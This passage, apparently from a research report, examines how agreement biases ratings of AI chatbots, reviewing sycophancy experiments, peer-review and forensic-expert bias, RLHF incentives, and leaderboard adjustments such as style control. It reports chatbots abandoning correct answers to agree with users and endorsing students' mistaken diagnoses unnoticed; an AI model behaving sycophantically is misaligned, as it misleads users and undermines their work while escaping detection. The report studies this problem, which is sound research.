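| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions had similar factual knowledge, but they differed greatly in how often they kept a correct answer. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

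Users didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. One reason may be that the baseline was already very agreeable. On three tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the baseline matched it 72% to 80% of the time. In 95% of comparisons, excluding ties, its feedback on a piece of work was also more positive when the user claimed to like the work. The figure for the strongly sycophantic version was 90%. The ratings also had little room to rise, since the baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences.

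Approval therefore seems to rise as a chatbot becomes moderately agreeable and then level off. This doesn't mean that users prefer wrong answers, because the raters never saw the chatbots' TruthfulQA answers, and the policy questions had no agreed answers. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so users may have rated the objective version lower because of how it expressed disagreement.

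In another study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI judge that did not know which version had helped scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. For an easy task like this, a sycophantic assistant may do little harm to the result, so users would not be able to tell from the result that it was sycophantic.

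### Sycophancy that users don't notice

On a harder task, sycophancy did considerable harm and most users still didn't notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. When a student suggested a mistaken diagnosis, the highly sycophantic chatbot tended to endorse it and the other tended to correct it. The researchers meant the two to behave alike when students had no misconception, and tests found no significant difference in accuracy on such questions.

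Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the more sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference, and another five mentioned only features such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some students blamed themselves for the poor results. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had done badly because the student's own questions were irrelevant or uninformed.

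This experiment comes closer to measuring competence than the studies of political discussion, because the students rated how much each chatbot helped with a task that had a measurable result. The sycophantic chatbot performed worse but agreed more, so the equal ratings could mean that an agreement premium made up for the worse performance. They could also mean that novices couldn't judge the help they received, although the students had some sense of the outcome, since they believed their program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot. With only 24 students, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in rated helpfulness or reliability.

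In one case, a student seems to have penalized the less sycophantic chatbot for being right. The chatbot correctly said that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training data too closely. The student, who was already convinced otherwise, ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability because it had insisted that the program was overfitting.

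Users may react differently when sycophancy is easier to recognise. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied agreement and praise separately in an experiment where 224 Americans talked to GPT-4o about self-driving cars. The chatbot began with a neutral overview. After the participant gave an opinion, it either shifted to support that opinion or continued to present both sides. Its tone was also either full of compliments or plain and professional.

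Among the complimentary chatbots, participants rated the one that shifted toward the user's opinion as less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Among the plain chatbots, they rated the one that shifted as more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Sun and Wang's statistical analysis linked these differences to "cognitive trust", which participants rated on scales such as uninformed to informed and inexpert to expert. A chatbot that adopts the user's opinion without compliments may therefore seem more expert, while one that adds lavish praise may seem insincere.

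The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The interaction between agreement and praise was only moderately significant (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and encouragement and the plain ones 4.81. Sun and Wang did not vary authenticity itself, so they can't show that it caused the change in trust.

Other research also suggests that the manner of agreement matters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants read conversations between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers found three components of sycophancy. Participants tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited about the conversation and badly of those that flattered the user or tried too hard to please. Uncritical agreement, the third component,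 wasn't consistently linked to a good or bad opinion of the chatbot. These participants were judging flattery of someone else, though, and might have been more forgiving if the chatbot had flattered them.

### From approval to training

Developers use user ratings in training, which can also make future chatbots more sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' excessive agreeableness partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers using this method usually collect preference votes and use them to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which responses raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

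The votes don't record why a rater preferred a response. Suppose users often mention a mistaken belief, and the chatbot can either correct it or go along with it. If raters can spot the mistake, the correction may win most votes. If they can't, both responses look equally accurate to them, and even a slight preference for agreement can decide the result. If the agreeable response wins 55 votes out of 100, the reward model learns to score it slightly higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards whichever response scores higher. The chatbot can end up agreeing in far more than 55% of such cases. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it.

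This problem is worst when users rate the responses themselves, because people who hold a mistaken belief are the least likely to recognise that a response endorsing it is wrong. The students in Bo and colleagues' study were in this position, and so were the participants in He and colleagues' study who accepted mistaken verdicts from fact-checking chatbots.

Evidence that real preference data favour agreement goes back to a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, responses that agree with users can be preferred in such data even when they are no more truthful. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but their own experiments measured ratings and did not train a model on them.

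User feedback appears to have helped make one version of GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew that update in April 2025. Bo and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, it mattered how much weight OpenAI gave to user approval, as well as that it used it at all.

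Withdrawing an update does not remove the sycophancy that was there before. Researchers have tried to reduce it through further training on targeted examples, reinforcement learning, and direct changes to a model's internal activity. But at baseline, GPT-5.4-mini, a much later OpenAI model, still often agreed with users and gave up correct answers. If Sun and Wang are right that users find quiet agreement more authentic, developers who remove only the obvious flattery could make the remaining agreement more convincing.

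Naveed and Fain's instructions to put accuracy first raised the model's accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, so developers can reduce sycophancy considerably without retraining a model. But the same instructions lowered user satisfaction by about 0.6 points out of 5, so companies that compete on user ratings have a reason not to use them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

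## Whether expert evaluators show the same bias

The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could not tell which chatbot had given them better help with their programs. An experienced machine-learning engineer probably could have, but experts also tend to have firmer opinions about their subject than novices, and may find it hard to judge work fairly when they dislike its conclusions. Most of the evidence for this comes from experts judging people's work rather than an AI's.

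### Reviewers and unwelcome results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether scientific reviewers judge a study's methods by its results. He sent a short paper about an invented experiment to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and 67 returned a review. The journal promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work. Critics had recently argued that rewards backfire because children lose interest in an activity once the rewards stop, and behaviourists had almost uniformly denied it. In the invented experiment, preschool children earned toys by solving puzzles, and the researchers later checked whether the children still chose to do puzzles without a reward.

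Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed interested. In another, Mahoney swapped their results with those of children who had played with the puzzles without earning toys, so that rewards seemed to do harm. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 when the results favoured rewards and 2.4 when they didn't. A third group, who saw no results, rated the methods 3.4. Reviewers may therefore have both raised their ratings for welcome results and lowered them for unwelcome ones.

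A typing error in the paper accidentally provided a second test. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who read the welcome results, 25% pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who read the unwelcome ones. The criticism was accurate, so an editor who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The two groups differed in how hard they looked for mistakes, or in how willing they were to mention them.

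These comparisons are between groups of only 12 and 14 reviewers. The gap in the methods ratings is about 0.8 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 points. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. Two other groups, who read ambiguous results, don't fit the pattern. Their ratings did not depend reliably on whether the paper's discussion section defended or criticised rewards, and they pointed out the typing error more often when it defended rewards (54% against 29%).

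Reviewers can also prefer some results without having a theory to defend. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. They rated the methods of the same clinical trial higher, and found fewer errors in it, when it reported a positive finding than when it reported no difference. That preference can't explain Mahoney's result, because both of his main versions reported a clear difference between the groups of children.

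Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment compared scientists with opposite beliefs. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, he sent questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% respectively replied. Each respondent evaluated an invented test of telepathy. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the methods, such as how well the experimenters had separated the "sender" from the "receiver". Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that supported their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

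Sceptics may have had a better reason than parapsychologists to let the result affect their ratings. Suppose a sceptic thinks a telepathy study is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw, and expects sound studies to report telepathy 5% of the time and flawed ones 50%. A positive result then lowers the chance that the study is sound from 50% to about 9% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50)). A believer who expects half of all studies to report telepathy, sound or not, learns nothing about the study's quality from the result. But this reasoning concerns flaws the reader can't see, so it doesn't justify a sceptic giving a lower mark to the same description of how the sender and receiver were kept apart.

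Politics can have a similar effect on reviewers. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe an early experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues in which psychologists each reviewed one of two versions of a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. One version concluded that the activists had better well-being than other students, and the other concluded the opposite. Left-leaning psychologists rated the first version significantly higher.

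More recently, in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between a majority and a minority. The researchers rated the same design as better and more relevant when its conclusion suited a left-liberal view. The conclusion made no similar difference for a study on a topic without political significance, which suggests that the researchers were reacting to the politics of the finding rather than simply preferring one kind of result.

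### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Experts' scores can also shift towards the side that employs them. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues published *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, which reports an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts trained for two days on two standard tools for assessing the risk that sex offenders will reoffend. A few weeks later they returned to score four offenders for $400. They all received the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and each met an actor who played a lawyer for their supposed side.

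Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a typical prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts would.

The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so shared values don't explain the gap. The actors also made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work, so the gap may reflect loyalty, money or persuasion. The closest parallel for AI is an evaluator hired by the model's maker or a competitor. Such an evaluator could favour a model despite disliking its politics.

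Values can still influence who does the evaluating. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about cases that could end in a death sentence. The more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence and the more likely they were to refuse such cases altogether. If AI evaluators also avoid companies whose values they object to, a company could end up with a largely sympathetic panel without asking about anyone's views.

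Experts do not seem to recognise the problem in themselves. Murrie and a colleague later sent participants their scores to compare with the others', but this did little to change the participants' view of their own objectivity, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators considered themselves less biased than their colleagues and suggested willpower and introspection as remedies. Nisbett and Wilson's students were also unaware of what had influenced their ratings.

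### Whether researchers favour like-minded teams

Borjas and Breznau's study does not show an agreement premium among experts, although it seems well suited to testing for one. It reanalyses a project in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams had first stated their views on immigration policy. Four or five other participants then scored each statistical design from a written description, without knowing who had proposed it or what results it had produced.

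Designs from teams with moderate views scored highest, averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean. Designs from anti-immigration teams averaged 0.03 above it, and those from pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. Pro-immigration teams scored lower than anti-immigration teams even though they outnumbered them 31 to nine. If reviewers had strongly favoured their own side's designs, the larger group should have scored higher.

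This doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Borjas and Breznau group scores by the views of the team that wrote the design, whereas a direct test would compare the scores that pro- and anti-immigration reviewers gave the same design. Reviewers also saw neither names nor results, so they had little to react to.

Borjas and Breznau argue that reviewers' politics could not have affected the average scores, because the project assigned reviewers at random. But random assignment only gives every design a similar mix of reviewers. If most reviewers lean one way politically and prefer designs that suit their views, those designs will still get higher averages. The same applies to a random sample of graders from a profession that leans left or right.

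The study's main claim is that a team's views on immigration influenced its findings. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that this result depends on a coding error that effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams, and that it is no longer statistically significant once they correct the error. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply. The dispute does not concern how reviewers scored the teams' designs.

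### What makes experts more or less biased

Explicit criteria seem to help when they leave little to interpretation. Of the two tools Murrie and colleagues used, the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as an offender's age and earlier convictions, while the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, also requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. According to an account from Palo Alto University, which side had hired the experts affected their PCL-R scores more than their Static-99R scores.

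Mahoney's reviewers also had criteria, because he asked them to use the ones their journal had published. But they still had to decide for themselves whether a paper's methods were poor, marginal, adequate or good. They expected their ratings of the methods to agree with other reviewers' at 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. A criterion such as "the code passes these 40 tests" limits a grader's discretion far more than "the code is well designed".

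Knowing the task helps most when experts can find out whether they were right. Experts do well when a task has regular patterns, clear standards and frequent feedback, according to research summarised in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). They do badly at tasks that lack these features, such as long-range political forecasting. A programmer soon learns whether a change broke the software, but someone who grades an AI's advice on immigration policy may never learn whether the advice would have worked.

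Expertise can also make bias more effective. Kunda argued that people need a plausible justification for the conclusion they want, and experts are better at finding one. Most research has weaknesses, so an expert who dislikes a result can usually cite a real one. A novice who disliked the results of Mahoney's invented study might only have felt that something was wrong with it, whereas a trained reviewer could question the sample, the controls or the statistics. One reviewer of the unwelcome version complained of "so many problems with this paper", while a reviewer of the welcome version found "little to criticize".

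*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) suggests that evaluators may attend to evidence selectively even when their final ratings don't change. People playing expert witnesses assessed whether a statement was credible. The side that hired them made no significant difference to their credibility ratings, but those working for the defence focused more on evidence against the statement. An evaluation that records only a final score would miss this difference in attention.

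Requiring experts to explain their scores might limit the bias, although the evidence is mixed. In Koehler's experiment, sceptics' written comments were less critical of the well-designed studies than of the poorly designed ones, even though the results had strongly influenced their numerical ratings. The blog's author suggests that the sceptics could not justify a low mark in detail. Mahoney's reviewers, however, evidently were able to give detailed reasons for their low marks.

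The effect of accountability probably depends on who will read the grader's explanation. If graders know that someone with different politics will check their work, they have a reason to look for flaws even in answers they agree with. If they answer to someone who wants a particular result, accountability could increase their bias. The experts in Murrie's study expected a lawyer to use their scores and perhaps to hire them again.

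### Attitudes to AI and ratings of its arguments

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked whether people's opinions of AI affect how they rate its reasoning. Their raters were students at a Chinese university, not experts. Each student rated the logical argument of two short texts about critical thinking among Chinese children. One, by a chatbot, was clearly organised but cited made-up research, while the other, by a student, was livelier but less logical. The researchers did not say which was which, but about nine in ten of the 129 students in the first part of the study guessed correctly.

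In the second part, 204 students rated the same texts and answered 23 questions about AI writing. Half scored the AI text lower and 32% scored it higher. Of five kinds of opinion about AI writing, the students' view of its logic was most strongly related to the gap between their two scores (p = 0.001). Their general attitude to using AI for writing was not significantly related to the gap.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people who think AI reasons well overrate its arguments, but the averages they report suggest the opposite. Students who gave the AI text the higher score had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic than those who gave it the lower score (3.46 against 3.76 on a six-point scale). This may be a labelling mistake, but it leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. Students also appear to have answered the questions about AI after rating the texts, so some may have based their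 opinion of AI's logic on the text they had just read.

Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns expectations about competence, not shared values. But the first part of the study has another example of selective attention. Students who preferred the AI text tended to accept its invented research as real, while those who preferred the human text often overlooked its weak logic.

Instruction didn't clearly solve the problem. Eighty of the 129 students had heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before rating the texts. They gave the human text lower scores than the other students (3.78 against 4.20 out of 5), but rated the AI text about the same. The lecture may have made them more critical of appealing prose. But the lecture group were undergraduates in writing classes and the others were master's students, so the groups might have rated the texts differently even without the lecture.

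### How much room expert judgment leaves

Experts who grade political content can agree fairly well when they have detailed rules. Goldfarb and colleagues work with Forum AI, a company that turns experts' standards into automated evaluations. They gave two experts a flowchart for deciding whether an AI's answer to a political question was neutral. The flowchart has different rules for different kinds of request, so an AI doesn't fail for arguing one side when the user asked it to.

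The experts judged about 160 answers. Their agreement on whether an answer passed the test was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since roughly 100 of the answers failed, this implies that the experts disagreed on about one answer in eight. Their agreement on whether the failed answers leaned left, right or neither way was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. They agreed more closely (0.83) on what type of source an answer cited, which is a more factual question.

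These figures measure how consistently two people applied the rules, not whether their politics affected the result. Forum AI recruits advisers from both American parties to try to avoid a shared political bias, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have reached different verdicts. The experts were also grading neutrality rather than competence.

Judging research proposals leaves more room for opinion. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. They estimated that people would match the experts' choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

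Suppose two equally good models each write one proposal in each of 100 pairs, and each model wins 50 pairs according to the experts' labels. A grader who disagrees with the labels on 23 pairs at random will still give each model about 50 wins. If the grader instead sides with the model whose values they share in all 23 disagreements, that model will win 73 to 27. This is the largest effect bias could have on a grader who matches 77% of the labels. The real effect could be far smaller, since graders may disagree with the labels for reasons unrelated to their values.

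### From reviewers to AI evaluators

None of these studies had AI researchers, professional graders or red-teamers (people who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour) score equally good work from models whose values they shared and models whose values they didn't. The evidence from judgments of human work applies most directly when an AI's output reaches a conclusion the expert cares about. An economist grading an AI's report on the minimum wage is in much the same position as Mahoney's reviewers, and so is a safety researcher grading a proposal that assumes a risk they consider exaggerated.

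Mahoney's finding applies much less directly to tasks unrelated to the AI's values. The reviewers disliked what the paper concluded, whereas a programmer who checks an AI's code usually has no political conclusion to dislike. The journalists in Alabrese and colleagues' experiment are a closer parallel, because they rated scientists as less credible for political tweets. But they had only a short profile to judge from and no work to examine, while a programmer who can run the code has much better evidence.

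The size of the effect is even harder to apply to AI evaluation. Mahoney chose reviewers from a journal that campaigned for one side of a dispute, and Koehler chose people who had joined organisations for or against parapsychology. An ordinary grader may care less about an AI's politics than these participants did about their own field. But some AI researchers have strong views about particular companies and about how dangerous AI is.

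Red-teamers who dislike a model might rate it as more capable, the opposite of an agreement premium. Someone who distrusts a model may search harder and longer for dangerous skills than someone who trusts it, and so find more of them.

Researchers could adapt Mahoney's typing error into a direct test. They could plant the same mistakes in several pieces of AI-written code or analysis, show each expert a statement of the model's supposed values, and count how many mistakes the expert reports. If experts reported more mistakes when they disagreed with those values, the values would be affecting how closely they read.

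## How the bias changes rankings, and how to adjust for it statistically

A leaderboard score combines thousands of votes, so random differences between voters largely cancel out. The agreement premium cancels out only if voters who share one chatbot's values are balanced by voters who share its rival's. Otherwise, collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

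### From votes to points

Most preference leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of chatbots A and B, and *a* − *b* is the *log-odds* of a vote for A, the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 60% of the votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds are about 0.41. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

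Leaderboards usually convert strengths to Elo-style points, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / 2.303, or about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes.

A leaderboard can rank two chatbots that voters have never compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking model estimates that A is stronger than C. An agreement premium can spread the same way. If A beats B only because voters share A's politics, and B and C are equally strong, A will also appear stronger than C, even if nobody compares A with C.

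### The rater pool and the prompts

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A favours stricter gun laws and B opposes them. When their values show, each voter's log-odds of choosing the one whose values they share rise by 0.2. If every voter shares A's values, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 rating points. If 60% share A's values and 40% share B's, A wins 51% and leads by about 7 points.

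Values don't show in every conversation, though. The table gives A's false lead in points for different pools of voters and different mixes of prompts.

| Voters who share A's values | Values show in every prompt | In one prompt in 10 | In one prompt in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For small premiums, the false lead is roughly

174 × premium × (share who agree with A − share who agree with B) × share of prompts where values show

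The false lead is the product of these quantities, so halving any one of them halves it. The make-up of the pool and the choice of prompts therefore matter as much as the size of the premium.

The premium of 0.2 is invented. The gap of 0.4 standard deviations in Eder and colleagues' debates would correspond to a premium of roughly 0.45 if it carried over to votes, but every participant in that experiment discussed a disputed policy. Politics made up only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), which is the source of the table's figure of one in 200. People who visit a leaderboard to test chatbots may ask about politics more often.

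A chatbot's values can also show in its advice about family or work. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared chatbots on topics they chose. An AI judge classified 10.5% of the conversations as personal advice, so one in ten may be a realistic share of prompts where values show, if a chatbot's moral views influence its advice.

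Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists the top three models on its September 2025 leaderboard at 1,113, 1,094 and 1,075 points, each with a margin of error of roughly 5 to 9 points. A false gain of 35 points would have lifted the third model almost level with the first. A false gain of 7 points would not have changed their order and would have been hard to distinguish from chance. But after about 10,000 votes between two equally good chatbots, a false lead of 7 points would be statistically significant.

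The premium affects a comparison only when the voter agrees more with one chatbot than with the other. Americans tend to see nearly all popular chatbots as left-leaning, so the premium may mostly cancel out in many comparisons. A chatbot with unusual politics would gain or lose the most.

### What leaderboards know about their voters

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, does not appear to publish data on its voters' politics or values. Its *FAQ* describes them as a diverse global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users, but gives no figures. When the company, then called LMArena, released 140,000 conversations, the main data fields it listed covered the conversation, the vote and the type of prompt, but not the voter's politics, age or country (LMArena, 2025). The conversations were in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English.

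Scale AI reports more about its users, but not their politics. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. Young graduates in the United States tend to lean left, but only a quarter of these users live in North America, so it's hard to infer the politics of the whole pool from their age and education. A single left–right question might not help much either, since a voter in Japan and a voter in Brazil could mean different things by the same answer.

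Without such data, outsiders can't calculate how far agreement has shifted these rankings. They can only put limits on the shift by assuming a premium, an imbalance and a mix of prompts, as in the table.

### Weighting the groups

When evaluators know their raters' values, the simplest adjustment is to group raters by the chatbot they agree with, average each group's scores, and give the groups equal weight. Suppose raters score chatbots A and B out of ten, and everyone adds 0.3 points to the one they agree with. If 70% of the raters agree with A and 30% with B, A's average rises by 0.21 points (0.7 × 0.3) and B's by 0.09, so the bias gives A a false advantage of 0.12 points. With equal weights, both averages rise by 0.15 points and the false advantage disappears.

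Equal weighting works only if the two groups have the same premium. Suppose A's sympathisers add 0.3 points and B's add only 0.1. With equal weights, A gains 0.15 points and B gains 0.05, which leaves a false gap of 0.1 points.

The ratings alone can't show that this gap is false. A's sympathisers rate A 0.3 points higher than B, and B's sympathisers rate A 0.1 points lower than B. The same ratings would result if A were really 0.1 points better and each group added a premium of 0.2 to the chatbot it sympathises with. There are three unknown quantities (the real difference and the two premiums) but only two measurements. To separate them, the evaluator needs some tasks where the quality of each chatbot's work is already known. If the two groups give the same ratings when the work is equally good, the premiums are 0.3 for A's sympathisers and 0.1 for B's.

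Petrova and colleagues use a more elaborate version of group weighting. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a baseline skill and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They estimate all the adjustments together so that they don't mistake a difference between age groups for a difference between parties. They also pull the adjustments towards zero, which limits how far a few unusual votes can move them.

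The 28 chatbots' ranks within a political group differed from their overall ranks by 1.5 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 2.8 for age groups. The political figure doesn't measure the agreement premium, because participants didn't know which chatbots they were comparing, and supporters of different parties may ask about different things or prefer different writing styles. The larger figure for age also suggests that much of the disagreement between raters has little to do with politics.

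Petrova and colleagues weight the groups in their leaderboard to match the census. That is sensible for finding out which chatbot the public would prefer, but it doesn't remove the premium. If 55% of the public share A's values and 45% share B's, a premium of 0.3 still leaves A with a false lead of 0.03 points.

Equal weighting has its own difficulty, because someone must define the groups. Petrova and colleagues recruited supporters of five British parties, of which only the Conservatives and Reform UK are on the right. Weighting the parties equally would give the right 40% of the total, while weighting left and right equally would give it 50%.

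Weighting also makes the results less precise when one group is small. If 90% of raters belong to one group and 10% to the other, weighting the groups equally increases the standard error by about two thirds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), which compares rankings from raters of different political leanings, includes only 447 right-leaning annotators and warns that some of its groups are small.

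### Style control as a precedent

Regression can adjust for several influences at once. Statisticians have long extended the Bradley–Terry model to account for the circumstances of a contest, and the software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) can adjust for home advantage. An agreement premium is a similar advantage, since a chatbot does better with voters who share its values.

Arena has adjusted for writing style in this way since 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard added four features of each answer to the model: its length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With one feature, the equation is

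log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *c* × (difference in style)

The regression estimates the coefficient *c* and the chatbots' strengths from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever chatbot writes them, *c* is positive, and a chatbot's estimated strength no longer includes the advantage of writing longer answers.

LMSYS measured the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting feature had a coefficient above 0.031. A length difference of one standard deviation was therefore worth about 43 points in a single vote, slightly more than the hypothetical agreement premium.

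The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later tried adding emojis and tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking once the regression controlled for this.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a variable for each bias.

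The same-company variable is the closest precedent for an agreement variable because it describes a match between the model and its context rather than a feature of the answer. An agreement variable could be 1 when the voter shares only A's values, −1 when the voter shares only B's, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient would be the advantage from agreement, in log-odds.

To use this adjustment, a leaderboard's operators would need to know each voter's values and the values each chatbot expressed. They would also need voters from both sides. If every voter sympathised with A, the variable would be 1 whenever A met B, and the regression could not separate the premium from A's real strength in those votes. Using a single coefficient also means assuming that both sides have the same premium. With premiums of 0.3 and 0.1, the regression would leave the same false gap of 0.1 as equal weighting.

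A leaderboard also couldn't safely borrow the coefficient from another study. Huang and colleagues asked people to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained, and estimated style coefficients in two rounds of voting. The coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second. For lists, it was 0.294 and then 0.222, compared with LMSYS's 0.031. Some of this variation is chance, since each round had only about a thousand votes or fewer, but the effect of style probably also depends on the voters and the chatbots. In August 2025, Arena returned its web-search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there.

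### Overcorrection

Style control can remove real quality along with bias. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The adjustment would attribute part of that answer's advantage to a preference for longer answers.

Scale AI may have had this problem when it adjusted for loading time. Its users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason for longer before answering, and those versions did better than their faster counterparts on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the slower version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, and some of that drop could be a penalty for reasoning that improved its answers.

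The size of the adjustment can matter a lot at the top of a ranking. In Huang and colleagues' first round, a chatbot trained by NVIDIA led the best agent-trained one by 21 points, 1,182 to 1,161. Adjusting for style left them nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094. Whether NVIDIA's chatbot was really better depends on how much its longer or better-formatted answers actually helped users, and we can't tell that from the votes.

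Adjusting for agreement carries a similar risk, because people often agree with an answer when it is right. Suppose chatbots A and B answer factual questions that each have two possible answers. A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, and the voters are experts who are right 90% of the time. When the chatbots give different answers, a voter has a 90% chance of choosing the one they agree with. When the answers are the same, the voter picks at random.

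A gives the only matching answer in 30% of comparisons and B in 14%. A therefore wins 56.4% of the votes and leads by about 45 rating points, entirely because it is more accurate. But if an analyst adds a variable to the regression for whether each answer matches the voter's own, that variable explains every difference in the votes, and the regression wrongly estimates that A and B are equally strong.

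The analyst could avoid this mistake by measuring agreement on a topic unrelated to the task. Whether a voter agrees with a chatbot about gun laws can't affect the accuracy of its budget summary, so it is a safer variable than whether the voter agrees with the summary's conclusions. Even then, a regression that ignored the type of task could remove some true halo, as in the earlier case of users who never ask a gambling-averse chatbot for betting work.

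### Modelling the raters

Raters also differ in how strictly they mark. This matters little for preference votes, because a strict voter is strict with both chatbots, but it matters more when each rater scores a different set of chatbots out of ten.

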